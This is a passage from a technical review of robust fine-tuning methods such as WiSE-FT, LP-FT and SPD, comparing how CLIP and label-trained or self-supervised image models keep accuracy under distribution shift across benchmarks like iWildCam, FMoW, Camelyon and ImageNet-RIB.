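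On iWildCam, most of AutoFT's advantage came from the shifted validation examples, which the other methods did not use. When Choi and colleagues replaced them with reference examples, the score under shift fell from 38.3 to 35.8, about level with FLYP. A loss learned on FMoW and reused on iWildCam scored 35.5, barely better than ordinary fine-tuning. AutoFT's results are therefore stronger evidence that tuning on a sample of shifted data helps than that AutoFT is a general way to preserve pretrained abilities. Shifted examples mattered less on the CIFAR-10 shifts, where AutoFT scored 95.1 with ordinary validation images and 95.5 with corrupted ones, compared with 93.6 for ordinary fine-tuning.

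The older methods differ less on iWildCam than on ImageNet. LP-FT beats full fine-tuning by 5.7 points on the ImageNet shifts and by 1.2 on FMoW, but trails it by 0.3 on iWildCam. Linear probing also beats full fine-tuning on the ImageNet shifts, but trails it by 8.7 points on FMoW and 3.9 on iWildCam. Kumar and colleagues' theory would predict this if CLIP's features suit these tasks less well. The features are still useful, since linear probing nearly triples the zero-shot score on iWildCam.

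### Conflicting results and newer methods

In Choi and colleagues' comparison, mixing did not improve full fine-tuning on iWildCam. The reference score did not change either, which suggests that their selection rule chose α = 1, meaning no mixing. The lack of improvement agrees with the 2025 paper on implicit ensembling but not with Wortsman and colleagues.

Morelli and colleagues report a worse result with CLIP ViT-B/16 on iWildCam. Under shift, an equal mixture scored 30.8, the best mixture (α = 0.8) scored 33.1, and ordinary fine-tuning scored 35.6. However, they took the ordinary fine-tuning result from another paper and probably mixed a weaker model. If they had mixed the same model, the best mixture could hardly have scored below it on both reference and shifted data, since setting α to 1 gives the fine-tuned model itself. Their results do show that an equal mixture can be a poor default,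 since increasing α from 0.5 to 0.8 raised the reference score by 6.2 points and the shifted score by 2.3.

Model size may explain part of the disagreement. Wortsman and colleagues used ViT-L/14@336px, while Choi and colleagues and Morelli and colleagues used the smaller ViT-B/16. Tuning may also matter, because a badly tuned run leaves more damage for mixing to repair. Choi and colleagues searched over learning rates and weight decays for every baseline. None of these studies varied model size and tuning separately on iWildCam.

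Morelli and colleagues also tested their own method, SAE-FT, which uses a sparse autoencoder during training to penalise the model for using features that were inactive on the same image before fine-tuning. SAE-FT scored 38.1 on iWildCam and 42.8 on FMoW, compared with 35.6 and 40.2 for ordinary fine-tuning. A simpler penalty on any change to the image representation did equally well on FMoW but scored only 34.7 on iWildCam. On four ImageNet shifts, SAE-FT scored 64.6 and the simpler penalty 64.5, both more than 5 points above ordinary fine-tuning. The simpler penalty keeps the representation's geometry almost unchanged, so its lower score than ordinary fine-tuning on iWildCam is evidence that preserving the pretrained model does not always help.

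CaRot, which adds a form of self-training to contrastive fine-tuning, did even less well outside ImageNet. It scored 4.6 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning on the four ImageNet shifts, but 6.4 points lower on iWildCam and 13.4 lower on FMoW. Its reference score on FMoW was also 16.7 points lower than ordinary fine-tuning's, so it seems to have learned the task badly.

In the same paper, Morelli and colleagues tested more directly whether models keep unrelated abilities after fine-tuning. They took models fine-tuned on ImageNet and used CLIP's text encoder to classify images from four other datasets, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Average accuracy was 86.7% before fine-tuning, 83.1% after ordinary fine-tuning, 86.5% with WiSE-FT and 87.8% with SAE-FT. WiSE-FT recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy, though on tasks that CLIP could already do well.

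### Medical images

In *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on Camelyon, a collection of microscope images of tissue with or without tumours. The test images came from a different hospital. CLIP's zero-shot classifier was right on 51.6% of them, about the same as chance.

Of LP-FT, WiSE-FT and model soups, WiSE-FT scored highest under shift when trained on all 302,436 images, 2.9 points above LP-FT and 4.7 above the soup. WiSE-FT also came first on iWildCam, 10.9 points ahead of LP-FT, and on the ImageNet shifts, so its lead on ImageNet appears to have carried over to the other shifts.

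On Camelyon, however, Singh and colleagues set α to 1, so the winning method was ordinary fine-tuning from the zero-shot classifier. This reverses the ranking on the ImageNet shifts, where LP-FT clearly beats ordinary fine-tuning. Mixing in the zero-shot classifier offered no benefit on Camelyon because that classifier did no better than chance.

The results also depended on the amount of fine-tuning data. With about 15,000 training images, LP-FT and the soup both did worse under shift than MSN, a reference model pretrained without captions. With the full training set, both did better than MSN.

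Choi et al. and Goyal et al. used a related dataset, PatchCamelyon, but drew their training and test images from the same source. Their results measure how well a method learns from a few examples and provide little evidence about its robustness to a new hospital.

### Misleading backgrounds

A new hospital or camera mostly changes how images look, whereas a misleading background, like the colours in ColoredMNIST, changes which cues go with which label. CounterAnimal, a dataset of 45 kinds of animal, tests the effect of misleading backgrounds. *SwordBench* (2026) describes it as having two parts, one showing each animal in its common surroundings and the other showing it against an unusual background. Zero-shot CLIP models do noticeably worse on the unusual backgrounds.

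Researchers disagree about how much of this drop comes from the background. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that reliance on backgrounds cannot fully explain it. With natural photographs, the two parts may also differ in ways other than background. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) avoids this problem by generating the backgrounds, so that each of 33 classes appears against the same range of settings.

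CounterAnimal's main result concerns CLIP before fine-tuning. To test fine-tuning, *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) turns the dataset into pairs of similar animals. In training, one bird might always appear on snow and the other always on grass, while most test images swap the two backgrounds. A model that learned to tell the birds apart by background would get the swapped images wrong. There seems to be no published comparison of WiSE-FT, LP-FT and the other robust methods on this test or on CounterAnimal itself, so it is unknown whether their ImageNet ranking holds there.

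The nearest evidence concerns linear probing. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) sorts the images in each class by how strongly they show misleading cues, then compares accuracy at the two ends of the ranking. Training a new final layer on ImageNet, with CLIP's image encoder frozen, significantly reduced effective robustness to the loss of these cues. The features had not changed, so the new layer must have used them less well. Freezing or preserving features is therefore not enough to prevent a model from learning a shortcut. WiSE-FT may also perform poorly here if zero-shot CLIP and its fine-tuned version rely on the same backgrounds.

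### Questions about images

*FRAMES-VQA* differs most from the usual tests, changing the model and the task as well as the shift. It uses PaliGemma, a three-billion-parameter Google model that reads an image and a question and writes an answer. This is an image-text model in a looser sense than CLIP. The researchers fine-tuned PaliGemma on the question-answering dataset VQAv2 using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

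They then tested it on nine other datasets. Six are close to VQAv2, with changes such as edited images, reworded questions or a different mix of answers. The other three differ more from it and include blurry user photographs and questions that require outside knowledge. FTP and SPD in the table are newer methods that limit how far layers' weights can move from their pretrained values.

| Method | VQAv2 (reference) | Six near shifts | Three far shifts | All nine shifts |
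|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 54.4 | 45.7 | 20.1 | 37.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 86.3 | 75.1 | 37.8 | 62.6 |
| Linear probing | 78.2 | 67.4 | 30.2 | 55.0 |
| LP-FT | 86.0 | 73.4 | 31.2 | 59.3 |
| WiSE-FT (α = 0.5) | 71.4 | 63.3 | 33.9 | 53.5 |
| FTP | 81.8 | 72.3 | 42.0 | 62.2 |
| SPD | 87.4 | 75.9 | 38.9 | 63.6 |

The ranking from the ImageNet shifts did not hold here. On those shifts, WiSE-FT (full fine-tuning with mixing) does best, followed by LP-FT, linear probing and ordinary fine-tuning. Here, ordinary fine-tuning did best of the four and WiSE-FT did worst.

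Ordinary fine-tuning raised the score on every shifted dataset, so there was no lost robustness to recover. The researchers suggest this is because fine-tuning kept the model structure and loss used in pretraining, much as FLYP does for CLIP. That could also explain why LP-FT did poorly, since PaliGemma does not need a new, randomly initialised final layer.

They attribute WiSE-FT's failure partly to a lack of linear connectivity, but their figures do not clearly support this. The equal mixture scored 1.0 point above the average of its endpoints on VQAv2 and 3.6 points above it under shift, so it met the requirement for linear connectivity at that point on the path. Their other explanation, that the original model was much weaker than the fine-tuned one, is also incomplete, because the gap was almost as large on FMoW and iWildCam, where Wortsman and colleagues' mixture beat both endpoints.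 The VQA experiment used only α = 0.5, so a mixture with more of the fine-tuned weights might have done better.

FTP did much better than WiSE-FT on the far shifts, beating ordinary fine-tuning by 4.2 points, though it lost 4.5 points on VQAv2. Staying close to the pretrained weights can therefore help even when the pretrained model answers badly. One possible reason is that the scoring rule compares each answer with human answers, so a model may understand an image and still lose marks for its wording.

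*SURE-VQA* (2024) extends this kind of testing to medicine, using the question-answering model LLaVA. After fine-tuning, a version specialised for medicine and a general version gave equally good answers in 64% to 90% of comparisons, so pretraining closer to the task gave no clear advantage.

### Why these tests cannot separate the method from CLIP

Changing the test data can show that a gain extends beyond ImageNet variants, as the FMoW and iWildCam results do for WiSE-FT. It can also reveal that a method's success depends on the usual benchmarks, as with CaRot. But it cannot show whether a method would work on models other than CLIP, because a method that preserves pretrained abilities in any model and one that suits only the weights produced by caption training would both work on CLIP.

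Failures are hard to interpret for the same reason. When mixing CLIP's original weights with the fine-tuned ones brings no improvement on iWildCam, the cause may be the method, or CLIP may have learned too little about camera-trap photographs for its original weights to help.

The shift is also rarely the only thing that changes. Moving from ImageNet to iWildCam changes the classes, the amount of fine-tuning data, the scoring rule and the quality of the zero-shot classifier. Zero-shot quality does not predict the results well. CLIP is weak on both FMoW and iWildCam before fine-tuning, yet the simple penalty on changes to the representation helped on FMoW but not on iWildCam. Separating the effect of the method from that of the model family requires keeping the test data fixed and replacing CLIP with a model trained without captions.

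## The same image tests with other pretrained models

Researchers have tried WiSE-FT, LP-FT, proximity penalties and weight averaging on other image-text models, and on models trained on labelled images or on images alone. If the benefits are specific to image-text models, models trained without captions should gain less. The results depend heavily on the baseline, because a method can do much better than ordinary fine-tuning and still leave a model less robust than it was before fine-tuning.

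### WiSE-FT on ALIGN, BASIC and JFT models

Wortsman and colleagues repeated their ImageNet experiment with four models from Google. ALIGN, BASIC-M and BASIC-L are image-text models like CLIP. The fourth, a ViT-H/14, is an ordinary classifier trained on JFT-300M, a private Google collection of about 300 million images labeled with some 18,000 classes.

The JFT model has no text encoder, so Wortsman and colleagues could not build a classifier from class names. Instead, they matched 973 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes to JFT classes by hand and copied the weights for those classes from the model's final layer. This gave them a classifier that had not been fitted to ImageNet's labels. They barred the model from predicting the other 27 classes and counted images of those classes as errors.

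The table gives average percentage accuracy on the five ImageNet shifts. The last column compares the equal mixture with the fine-tuned model on ImageNet itself.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | WiSE-FT (α = 0.5) | Gain over fine-tuning | Gain over original model | Change on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 58.1 | 53.8 | 63.0 | 9.2 | 4.9 | +0.4 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14@336px | 73.4 | 68.6 | 76.9 | 8.3 | 3.5 | +0.6 |
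| BASIC-L | 84.1 | 76.3 | 83.4 | 7.1 | −0.7 | +0.4 |
| BASIC-M | 74.5 | 73.2 | 77.3 | 4.1 | 2.8 | −0.6 |
| ALIGN | 74.6 | 75.0 | 78.4 | 3.4 | 3.8 | −1.9 |
| JFT ViT-H/14 | 65.3 | 69.8 | 72.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | −2.5 |

An equal mixture lowers the JFT model's ImageNet accuracy by 2.5 points. At α = 0.8 the drop is only 0.2 points, and the mixture is still 2.2 points more accurate than the fine-tuned model under distribution shift.

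Mixing improves on ordinary fine-tuning least for the JFT model, as the family-specific reading predicts. But the size of the improvement mostly tracks how much accuracy under shift the model lost in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning lowered BASIC-L's accuracy under shift by 7.8 points, and mixing recovered 7.1 of them. Fine-tuning raised the JFT model's accuracy under shift by 4.5 points, so mixing had no loss to recover, but the mixture still beat both the pretrained and fine-tuned models on four of the five shifts.

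The JFT model's mixture beats the average of its two endpoints by about 4.5 points, which puts it in the middle of the group. The gain is between 3 and 4 points for ALIGN and the two BASIC models, and about 6 and 7 points for the two CLIP models. WiSE-FT therefore does not depend on caption training. It may still depend on a starting model that can already classify most of the test images, which the hand-matching supplied here.

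For BASIC-L, mixing the original and fine-tuned weights mostly restores robustness lost in fine-tuning and adds little beyond the original model's. An equal mixture is slightly worse under shift than the original model. A mixture with only 20% weight on the fine-tuned model matches that model on ImageNet. Under shift, it beats the fine-tuned model by 7.1 points and the original by 0.9.

The fine-tuning also differed between models. Wortsman and colleagues used a peak learning rate of 0.00003 for CLIP but 0.000005 for ALIGN and the JFT model. They fine-tuned BASIC with a contrastive loss on half of ImageNet's training images. Higher learning rates had reduced CLIP's accuracy under distribution shift, so the lower rate could explain part of the smaller gains for ALIGN and JFT.

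Another of their experiments partly supports the family-specific reading. They averaged the outputs of zero-shot CLIP with those of EfficientNet-B6, a network trained separately from CLIP. EfficientNet-B6 is about as accurate on ImageNet as fine-tuned CLIP, but scores only 62.3% under shift. With equal weights, the average scored 75.9% under shift, one point below WiSE-FT on CLIP, and lost 0.3 points on ImageNet. EfficientNet-B6 had no CLIP features to preserve, so this gain came from adding a second classifier that already did well under shift. Much of WiSE-FT's gain on CLIP could arise in the same way.

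### LP-FT on models trained without captions

Kumar and colleagues tested LP-FT on ten shifts, and for five of them the pretrained model had seen neither captions nor labels. These models come from the MoCo family, which learns by giving two altered versions of the same image similar vectors and different images dissimilar ones. The ten shifts were:

- CIFAR-10 to STL, another collection with nine of the same classes, and CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1.
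- Living-17 and Entity-30, where the test contains other varieties of the same category. A model might learn "bear" from black bears and sloth bears and then face polar bears.
- FMoW, with satellite images of North America for training and of Africa and Europe for testing.
- DomainNet, with sketches for training and photographs, clip art and paintings for testing.
- ImageNet to ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet Sketch.

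They used CLIP for DomainNet and ImageNet and MoCo models for the rest. The table gives accuracy under shift.

| Shift | Pretrained model | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL | MoCo-v2 | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | MoCo-v2 | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| Entity-30 | MoCo-v2 | 60.7 | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| Living-17 | MoCo-v2 | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| FMoW | MoCo-TP | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
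| DomainNet | CLIP ResNet-50 | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| Average of all ten | | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |

On reference data the averages were 85.1% for full fine-tuning, 82.9% for linear probing and 85.7% for LP-FT.

LP-FT beat full fine-tuning on all five shifts tested with a MoCo model, so its benefit does not depend on training with captions. However, the average gain was only about 4 points with the MoCo models, compared with about 15 with CLIP, so CLIP accounts for most of the method's main reported gain of 10 points. Caption training may not be the reason for this gap, because the tests also differed, and the gain on DomainNet alone was 25 points.

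Linear probing on its own was less reliable. It scored 9.6 points below full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10.1 and 1.8 below on ImageNetV2, the two test sets most similar to their reference data. With the weaker MoCo-v1 on Living-17, it scored 66% under shift, against 71% for full fine-tuning. These exceptions fit the theory behind LP-FT, which assumes good features and a large shift. LP-FT also scored below full fine-tuning on FMoW's reference data, by 4.7 points.

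Conditions were favourable in the MoCo tests on Living-17, Entity-30 and FMoW, because pretraining had covered the same kind of images, though without their labels. MoCo-v2 was pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet images, and Living-17 and Entity-30 are subsets of ImageNet. MoCo-TP was pretrained on unlabelled FMoW images. The results are therefore weak evidence about shifts that pretraining did not cover.

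Kumar and colleagues also checked whether the features of a MoCo model change as their theory predicts. On Living-17, full fine-tuning moved the features of reference images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. LP-FT moved them far less, by 0.0011 and 0.0009. Under full fine-tuning, the features of shifted images moved 89% as far as those of reference images. This difference is in the predicted direction but small, whereas in the simplified theory features do not change at all in directions missing from the training data.

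### Fine-tuning on one ImageNet variant and testing on the rest

Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, compared pretraining data more systematically. Their benchmark, ImageNet-RIB, uses eight variants of ImageNet. Five are the usual shifts. ImageNet-Cartoon and ImageNet-Drawing are computer-made cartoon and pencil versions of ImageNet photographs, and ImageNet-C contains ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur and other damage. The procedure has four steps:

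1. Measure the pretrained model's accuracy on all eight sets.
2. Fine-tune it on one of them.
3. Measure the change in accuracy on each of the other seven, and average the seven changes.
4. Repeat with each set as the fine-tuning data, and average the eight results.

A score of zero means the model is as accurate on the other sets as it was before fine-tuning. The score excludes accuracy on the fine-tuning set, so a method that hardly changes the model automatically scores close to zero.

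The main comparison uses four ViT-B/16 models. Two were pretrained only on labelled images, one on ImageNet-1K (the usual ImageNet) and the other on the 14 million images of ImageNet-21K. The other two are CLIP models, one from OpenAI and the other trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of two billion captioned images. All four had been trained on ImageNet-1K before the experiment, so each started with a working classifier.

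The table includes two proximity penalties. EWC penalises changes to each weight in proportion to that weight's estimated importance, and LwF penalises changes to the model's outputs. The soup here averages the models from ordinary fine-tuning, EWC and LwF with the pretrained model, which an ordinary soup does not include.

| | ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-21K | OpenAI CLIP | LAION-2B CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
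| Accuracy before fine-tuning | 42.7 | 57.8 | 60.6 | 61.5 |
| *Average change after:* | | | | |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | +1.3 | −5.5 | −38.0 | −38.1 |
| Linear probing | +0.7 | −0.3 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| LP-FT | +2.3 | −2.6 | −36.9 | −37.1 |
| EWC | +2.8 | +0.6 | −12.7 | −12.5 |
| LwF | +3.1 | −1.0 | −33.1 | −33.9 |
| WiSE-FT (α = 0.5) | +3.6 | +1.7 | −18.1 | −21.6 |
| Soup | +3.9 | +2.2 | −16.0 | −17.9 |

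Ordinary fine-tuning cut the LAION-2B model's average accuracy from 61.5% to 23.4%. The ImageNet-1K model started 19 points behind and finished 21 points ahead.

Whether WiSE-FT appears to work better for image-text models depends on the baseline. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it improved the LAION-2B model by 16.5 points and the ImageNet-1K model by only 2.3. Compared with the models before fine-tuning, it left the LAION-2B model 21.6 points worse and the ImageNet-1K model 3.6 points better. It recovered part of the LAION-2B model's large loss from ordinary fine-tuning, while for the ImageNet-1K model it combined what was learned in pretraining with something useful from the new data.

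Hwang and colleagues tested eleven label-trained models of different sizes, including two ResNets. An equal mixture of the starting and fine-tuned weights improved on the starting model in all eleven cases, while ordinary fine-tuning did so in only one. This is the best evidence that WiSE-FT works beyond image-text models. However, all eleven models started with a trained ImageNet classifier, so the results do not cover models that lack one.

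Overlap between the test sets inflates some of these gains. ImageNet-Cartoon, ImageNet-Drawing and ImageNet-C all derive from the same photographs, and ImageNet-R shares images with ImageNet Sketch, so a model fine-tuned on one set may be tested on the same pictures in another style. ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet consist of separate photographs. After fine-tuning on these, the ImageNet-1K model gained 2.5, 0.7 and 2.1 points with WiSE-FT, less than the overall average of 3.6.

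LP-FT beat ordinary fine-tuning on ten of the eleven label-trained models, by at most 3 points. It gained only 1 point on the LAION-2B model. These models are a poor test of LP-FT because the method is meant to avoid starting with a badly matched final layer, and theirs were already well matched.

The LAION-2B model lost fewer points with EWC than with WiSE-FT, but models also learned less with EWC. When the ImageNet-1K model trained on ImageNetV2, its accuracy on those training images rose from 66% to 72% with EWC, 81% with WiSE-FT and 96% with ordinary fine-tuning.

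Hwang and colleagues also looked for the part of the network responsible for the collapse. One layer in the sixth block changed especially strongly in the two CLIP models. Freezing that layer increased the LAION-2B model's loss from 38.1 to 50.1 points, so freezing the part that changes most is not enough to preserve robustness.

### SigLIP and the ResNet exception

The CLIP models in that comparison had already been fine-tuned once, on ImageNet-1K, so Hwang and colleagues repeated the benchmark with image-text models that had only been pretrained, using their zero-shot classifiers. These included two versions of SigLIP, a Google model that classifies each image-caption pair as matching or not, independently of the rest of the batch.

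| Model | Pretraining data | Ordinary fine-tuning | WiSE-FT (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | LAION-100M | −7.3 | +1.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | −23.8 | −9.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | −33.0 | −17.5 |
| SigLIP | WebLI | −21.3 | −4.3 |
| SigLIP 2 | WebLI | −25.7 | −7.3 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | YFCC-15M | −2.6 | −3.4 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | CC-12M | −7.1 | −8.3 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | OpenAI | −24.1 | −29.1 |

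WiSE-FT recovered most of the accuracy that SigLIP lost in fine-tuning, but neither version got back to its starting accuracy. Among the models in the table, only the one trained on LAION-100M ended above its starting point, so caption training alone is not enough to cause a severe collapse. In these experiments, the collapse grew with the amount of pretraining data. The same pattern appeared when Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned the ViT-B/32 models to recognise 196 types of car. The LAION-2B model's ImageNet accuracy fell from 66.6% to 6.8%, while the LAION-100M model's fell only from 52.5% to 43.9%.

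WiSE-FT made all three CLIP ResNet-50 models worse than ordinary fine-tuning did. For the OpenAI version, the losses at the two endpoints averaged about 12 points, but the mixture lost 29. Accuracy between the two sets of weights fell below its level at either end, which is a clear failure of linear connectivity. The soup, which mixes four sets of weights, lost 35 points.

Neither the architecture nor caption training alone can explain this failure. A label-trained ResNet-50 lost 5.2 points with ordinary fine-tuning but gained 1.2 with WiSE-FT, and the CLIP transformers also improved.

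### How much of the collapse comes from the training settings

The 38-point losses depend on how Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned their models. They used SGD, a basic optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes), with a learning rate of 0.001, a standard choice for ImageNet classifiers. Studies of robust fine-tuning with CLIP usually use another optimiser, AdamW, with a learning rate near 0.00001.

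With AdamW at a learning rate of 0.00001, the LAION-2B model's loss fell from 38.1 points to 4.8, and it still fitted 99.7% of the fine-tuning images. These settings recovered twice as many points as WiSE-FT had. OpenAI's model lost 5.7 points, and two label-trained models changed by +1.7 and −2.2 points.

Hwang and colleagues point out that the two CLIP models still lost the most, but this holds for the versions that had already been fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. When the researchers started from CLIP's zero-shot classifier instead, the LAION-2B model lost only 2.6 points and OpenAI's lost 0.9, about as little as the label-trained models. Most of the difference between the families therefore disappears with suitable settings.

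Label-trained models can also collapse under unsuitable settings. With AdamW at the higher learning rate of 0.001, the two label-trained models lost 30.5 and 49.2 points, and the CLIP models lost even more. The contrast between +1.3 and −38.1 therefore shows that CLIP did badly with one particular recipe, not that pretraining on captions makes a model fragile in general.

The fine-tuning datasets in ImageNet-RIB are also much smaller. ImageNet-A has 7,500 images and ImageNet-R has 30,000, whereas ImageNet's training set has over a million. When Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned a LAION-2B model on small subsets of that training set, accuracy fell sharply both on ImageNet and under shift, with larger drops for smaller subsets. ImageNet-RIB is therefore a harsher test than the one used for WiSE-FT's original results, and the gains on the two are not directly comparable.

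Changing the mixing coefficient can also limit the damage. With the original SGD settings, the best mixture for the LAION-2B model contained 10% of the fine-tuned weights (α = 0.1). It reduced the drop under shift from 21.6 points to 2.4, but no mixture beat the original model. For the label-trained models, the best α was between 0.3 and 0.7, and the mixtures scored 2.3 to 4.7 points above the starting model. These coefficients were chosen using the test results, so the scores show what mixing could achieve at best.

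Hwang and colleagues reran only ordinary fine-tuning with the gentler settings, so it is unknown how WiSE-FT, LP-FT and the penalties compare on this benchmark when fine-tuning does little damage. That comparison would be the most useful for deciding between the two readings, because the methods would have no large collapse to repair.

### Penalties and averages without a zero-shot classifier

*Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (Tian, Huang and Kira, 2024) compares proximity penalties on both CLIP and a label-trained network. It introduces SPD, a selective version of L2-SP. At each training step, SPD checks each layer separately and pulls it back towards its pretrained weights only if the layer's overall movement so far points in a direction that would now increase the error.

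With CLIP on ImageNet, L2-SP scored within about a point of ordinary fine-tuning on four shifts, and SPD scored 3 to 4 points higher. The label-trained network was Swin-Tiny, pretrained on the full ImageNet collection of about 22,000 classes. It labelled every pixel of a photograph, and the shifted test added fog, blur, noise or changes in brightness. Its scores are the percentage overlap between predicted and true regions.

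| Method | Clean images | Corrupted images | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 44.0 | 22.0 |
| MARS-SP | 66.2 | 43.6 | 22.7 |
| L2-SP | 73.5 | 56.7 | 16.8 |
| SPD | 74.3 | 60.1 | 14.2 |

L2-SP helped Swin-Tiny far more than CLIP, the opposite of what the family-specific reading predicts. More than half of its 12.7-point gain on corrupted images also appeared on clean ones, so much of the benefit came from a better model overall. The drop from clean to corrupted images also shrank, which suggests that some of the benefit was robustness. The comparison with CLIP is loose because the task and the type of shift also differed. MARS-SP, which measures distance from the pretrained weights differently, did not help at all, so the form of the penalty matters too.

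Tian and colleagues expect the benefit to depend on what pretraining covered. Their example is Quickdraw, the doodle part of DomainNet. CLIP models they fine-tuned on other kinds of image stayed below 16% accuracy on it, with or without SPD, probably because CLIP's pretraining data included few such doodles.

Ramé and colleagues tested DiWA, their weight-averaging method, outside the CLIP family on DomainBed, a benchmark in which a model trains on several kinds of image and is then tested on a kind it has not seen. DomainBed fixes the code, the training procedure and the network, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, so differences between methods are easier to interpret. The usual practice is to train 20 models with different settings and keep the one with the best accuracy on held-out images of the training kinds. DiWA instead averages the weights of all 20 models or a selected subset. It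 needs no images of the unseen kind and produces a single network.

A larger version averages the models from 60 runs, trained on three different splits of the data. It benefited from both having more models and the variety in their training data, but it took too much compute to repeat the trials and measure the uncertainty. The method uses neither captions nor a zero-shot classifier. As with other soups, though, any benefit may come mostly from combining several models.

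## Whether the image gains measure what they seem to

Most of the evidence for robust fine-tuning compares a model's accuracy on ImageNet with its accuracy on five variants. That comparison can mislead if ImageNet is a poor reference for a model trained on other data, if the pretraining data already included images like those in the variants, or if the researchers tuned the ordinary fine-tuning baseline badly. Several groups have checked these possibilities, mainly with CLIP.

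### The choice of reference data

Effective robustness is accuracy under shift beyond what a model's accuracy on a reference set predicts, and that reference is nearly always ImageNet. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compares models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned Flickr images, by testing both on ImageNetV2. The YFCC models looked more robust with ImageNet as the reference, but the ranking reversed when held-out YFCC images were used instead. A model scores lower on a reference set that differs from its training data, so its predicted accuracy under shift is also lower and easier to exceed.

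Their remedy is to predict shifted accuracy from both references at once:

logit β(x, y) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b

Here x is accuracy on ImageNet and y is accuracy on held-out images from the other training set. They fitted w₁, w₂ and b to about 100 models, then did the same with LAION-15M, a sample of LAION's captioned web images. In the LAION comparison, the baseline explained 22% of the variation in ImageNet-R accuracy with ImageNet as the only reference, and 98% with both references.

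The table gives effective robustness in percentage points, averaged over the usual shifts except ImageNet-A. The ImageNet classifiers fall below zero in the single-reference columns because the fit includes all the models, not just those trained on ImageNet.

| Models | LAION comparison, ImageNet reference | LAION comparison, both references | YFCC comparison, ImageNet reference | YFCC comparison, both references |
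|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classifiers | −5.1 | 0.0 | −1.6 | 0.1 |
| CLIP before fine-tuning | 6.0 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| CLIP after ordinary fine-tuning | −1.3 | 2.0 | −1.0 | −0.3 |
| CLIP with WiSE-FT (α = 0.5) | 8.3 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 1.6 |

With both references, zero-shot CLIP's advantage over ImageNet classifiers almost disappears. WiSE-FT's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning falls from 9.6 points to 2.7 for the LAION models and from 4.3 to 1.9 for the YFCC models. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about WiSE-FT, because it is unclear what counts as the training data of a model made by mixing two sets of weights.

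Changing the baseline does not alter the raw accuracies, and Wortsman and colleagues' large CLIP model is still 8.3 percentage points more accurate on the shifted images with mixing than without. But it does change the explanation for the gain. Mixing in the pretrained weights probably restores accuracy on images like those in LAION, so the new baseline also predicts higher accuracy under shift. Much of the gain would then come from recovering accuracy on the kinds of images seen in pretraining, which should help less on images that pretraining did not cover.

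A reasonable objection to this correction is that the held-out LAION images probably include sketches and paintings, as LAION itself does, so controlling for accuracy on them removes some of the robustness in question. In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) kept ImageNet as the reference and found that, for almost all of the pretraining datasets, fine-tuning on ImageNet reduced CLIP's robustness but did not eliminate it.

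They also found that in many robust zero-shot models, a few features had activations far larger than the rest. This pattern faded with fine-tuning, and when they mixed the original and fine-tuned weights, its strength closely followed effective robustness. The ImageNet-based measure therefore tracks a real property of the network, though that property may itself be a product of the pretraining data.

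### What gave CLIP its robustness

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible sources of CLIP's robustness: the amount of training data, the kind of data, the captions, the text prompts used in testing, and the contrastive loss. Earlier work had ruled out the amount of data, because training on a random subset of the same data lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.

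To test whether training on captions makes a model more robust, researchers recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained a CLIP model on the images with this text and an ordinary classifier on the same images with class labels. The relationship between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under distribution shift was roughly the same for both models, and neither approached the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness, which is accuracy under shift beyond what ImageNet accuracy predicts.

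They also trained on YFCC-15M with almost no language, pretraining a network on the images alone and then fine-tuning it on the 11% of images whose titles or descriptions named exactly one ImageNet class. The network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under shift, close to the 37.9% and 19.9% of a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions. More than a hundred prompt variations gave no real gain in robustness, and contrastive training on ImageNet images gave little or none.

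The remaining explanation is the kind of data. The family-specific reading therefore needs rewording, because captions matter mainly as an easy way to train on varied web images. A model trained on equally varied images without captions should have as much robustness for robust fine-tuning to preserve. WiSE-FT's success with the JFT classifier fits this prediction.

### Removing similar images from pretraining

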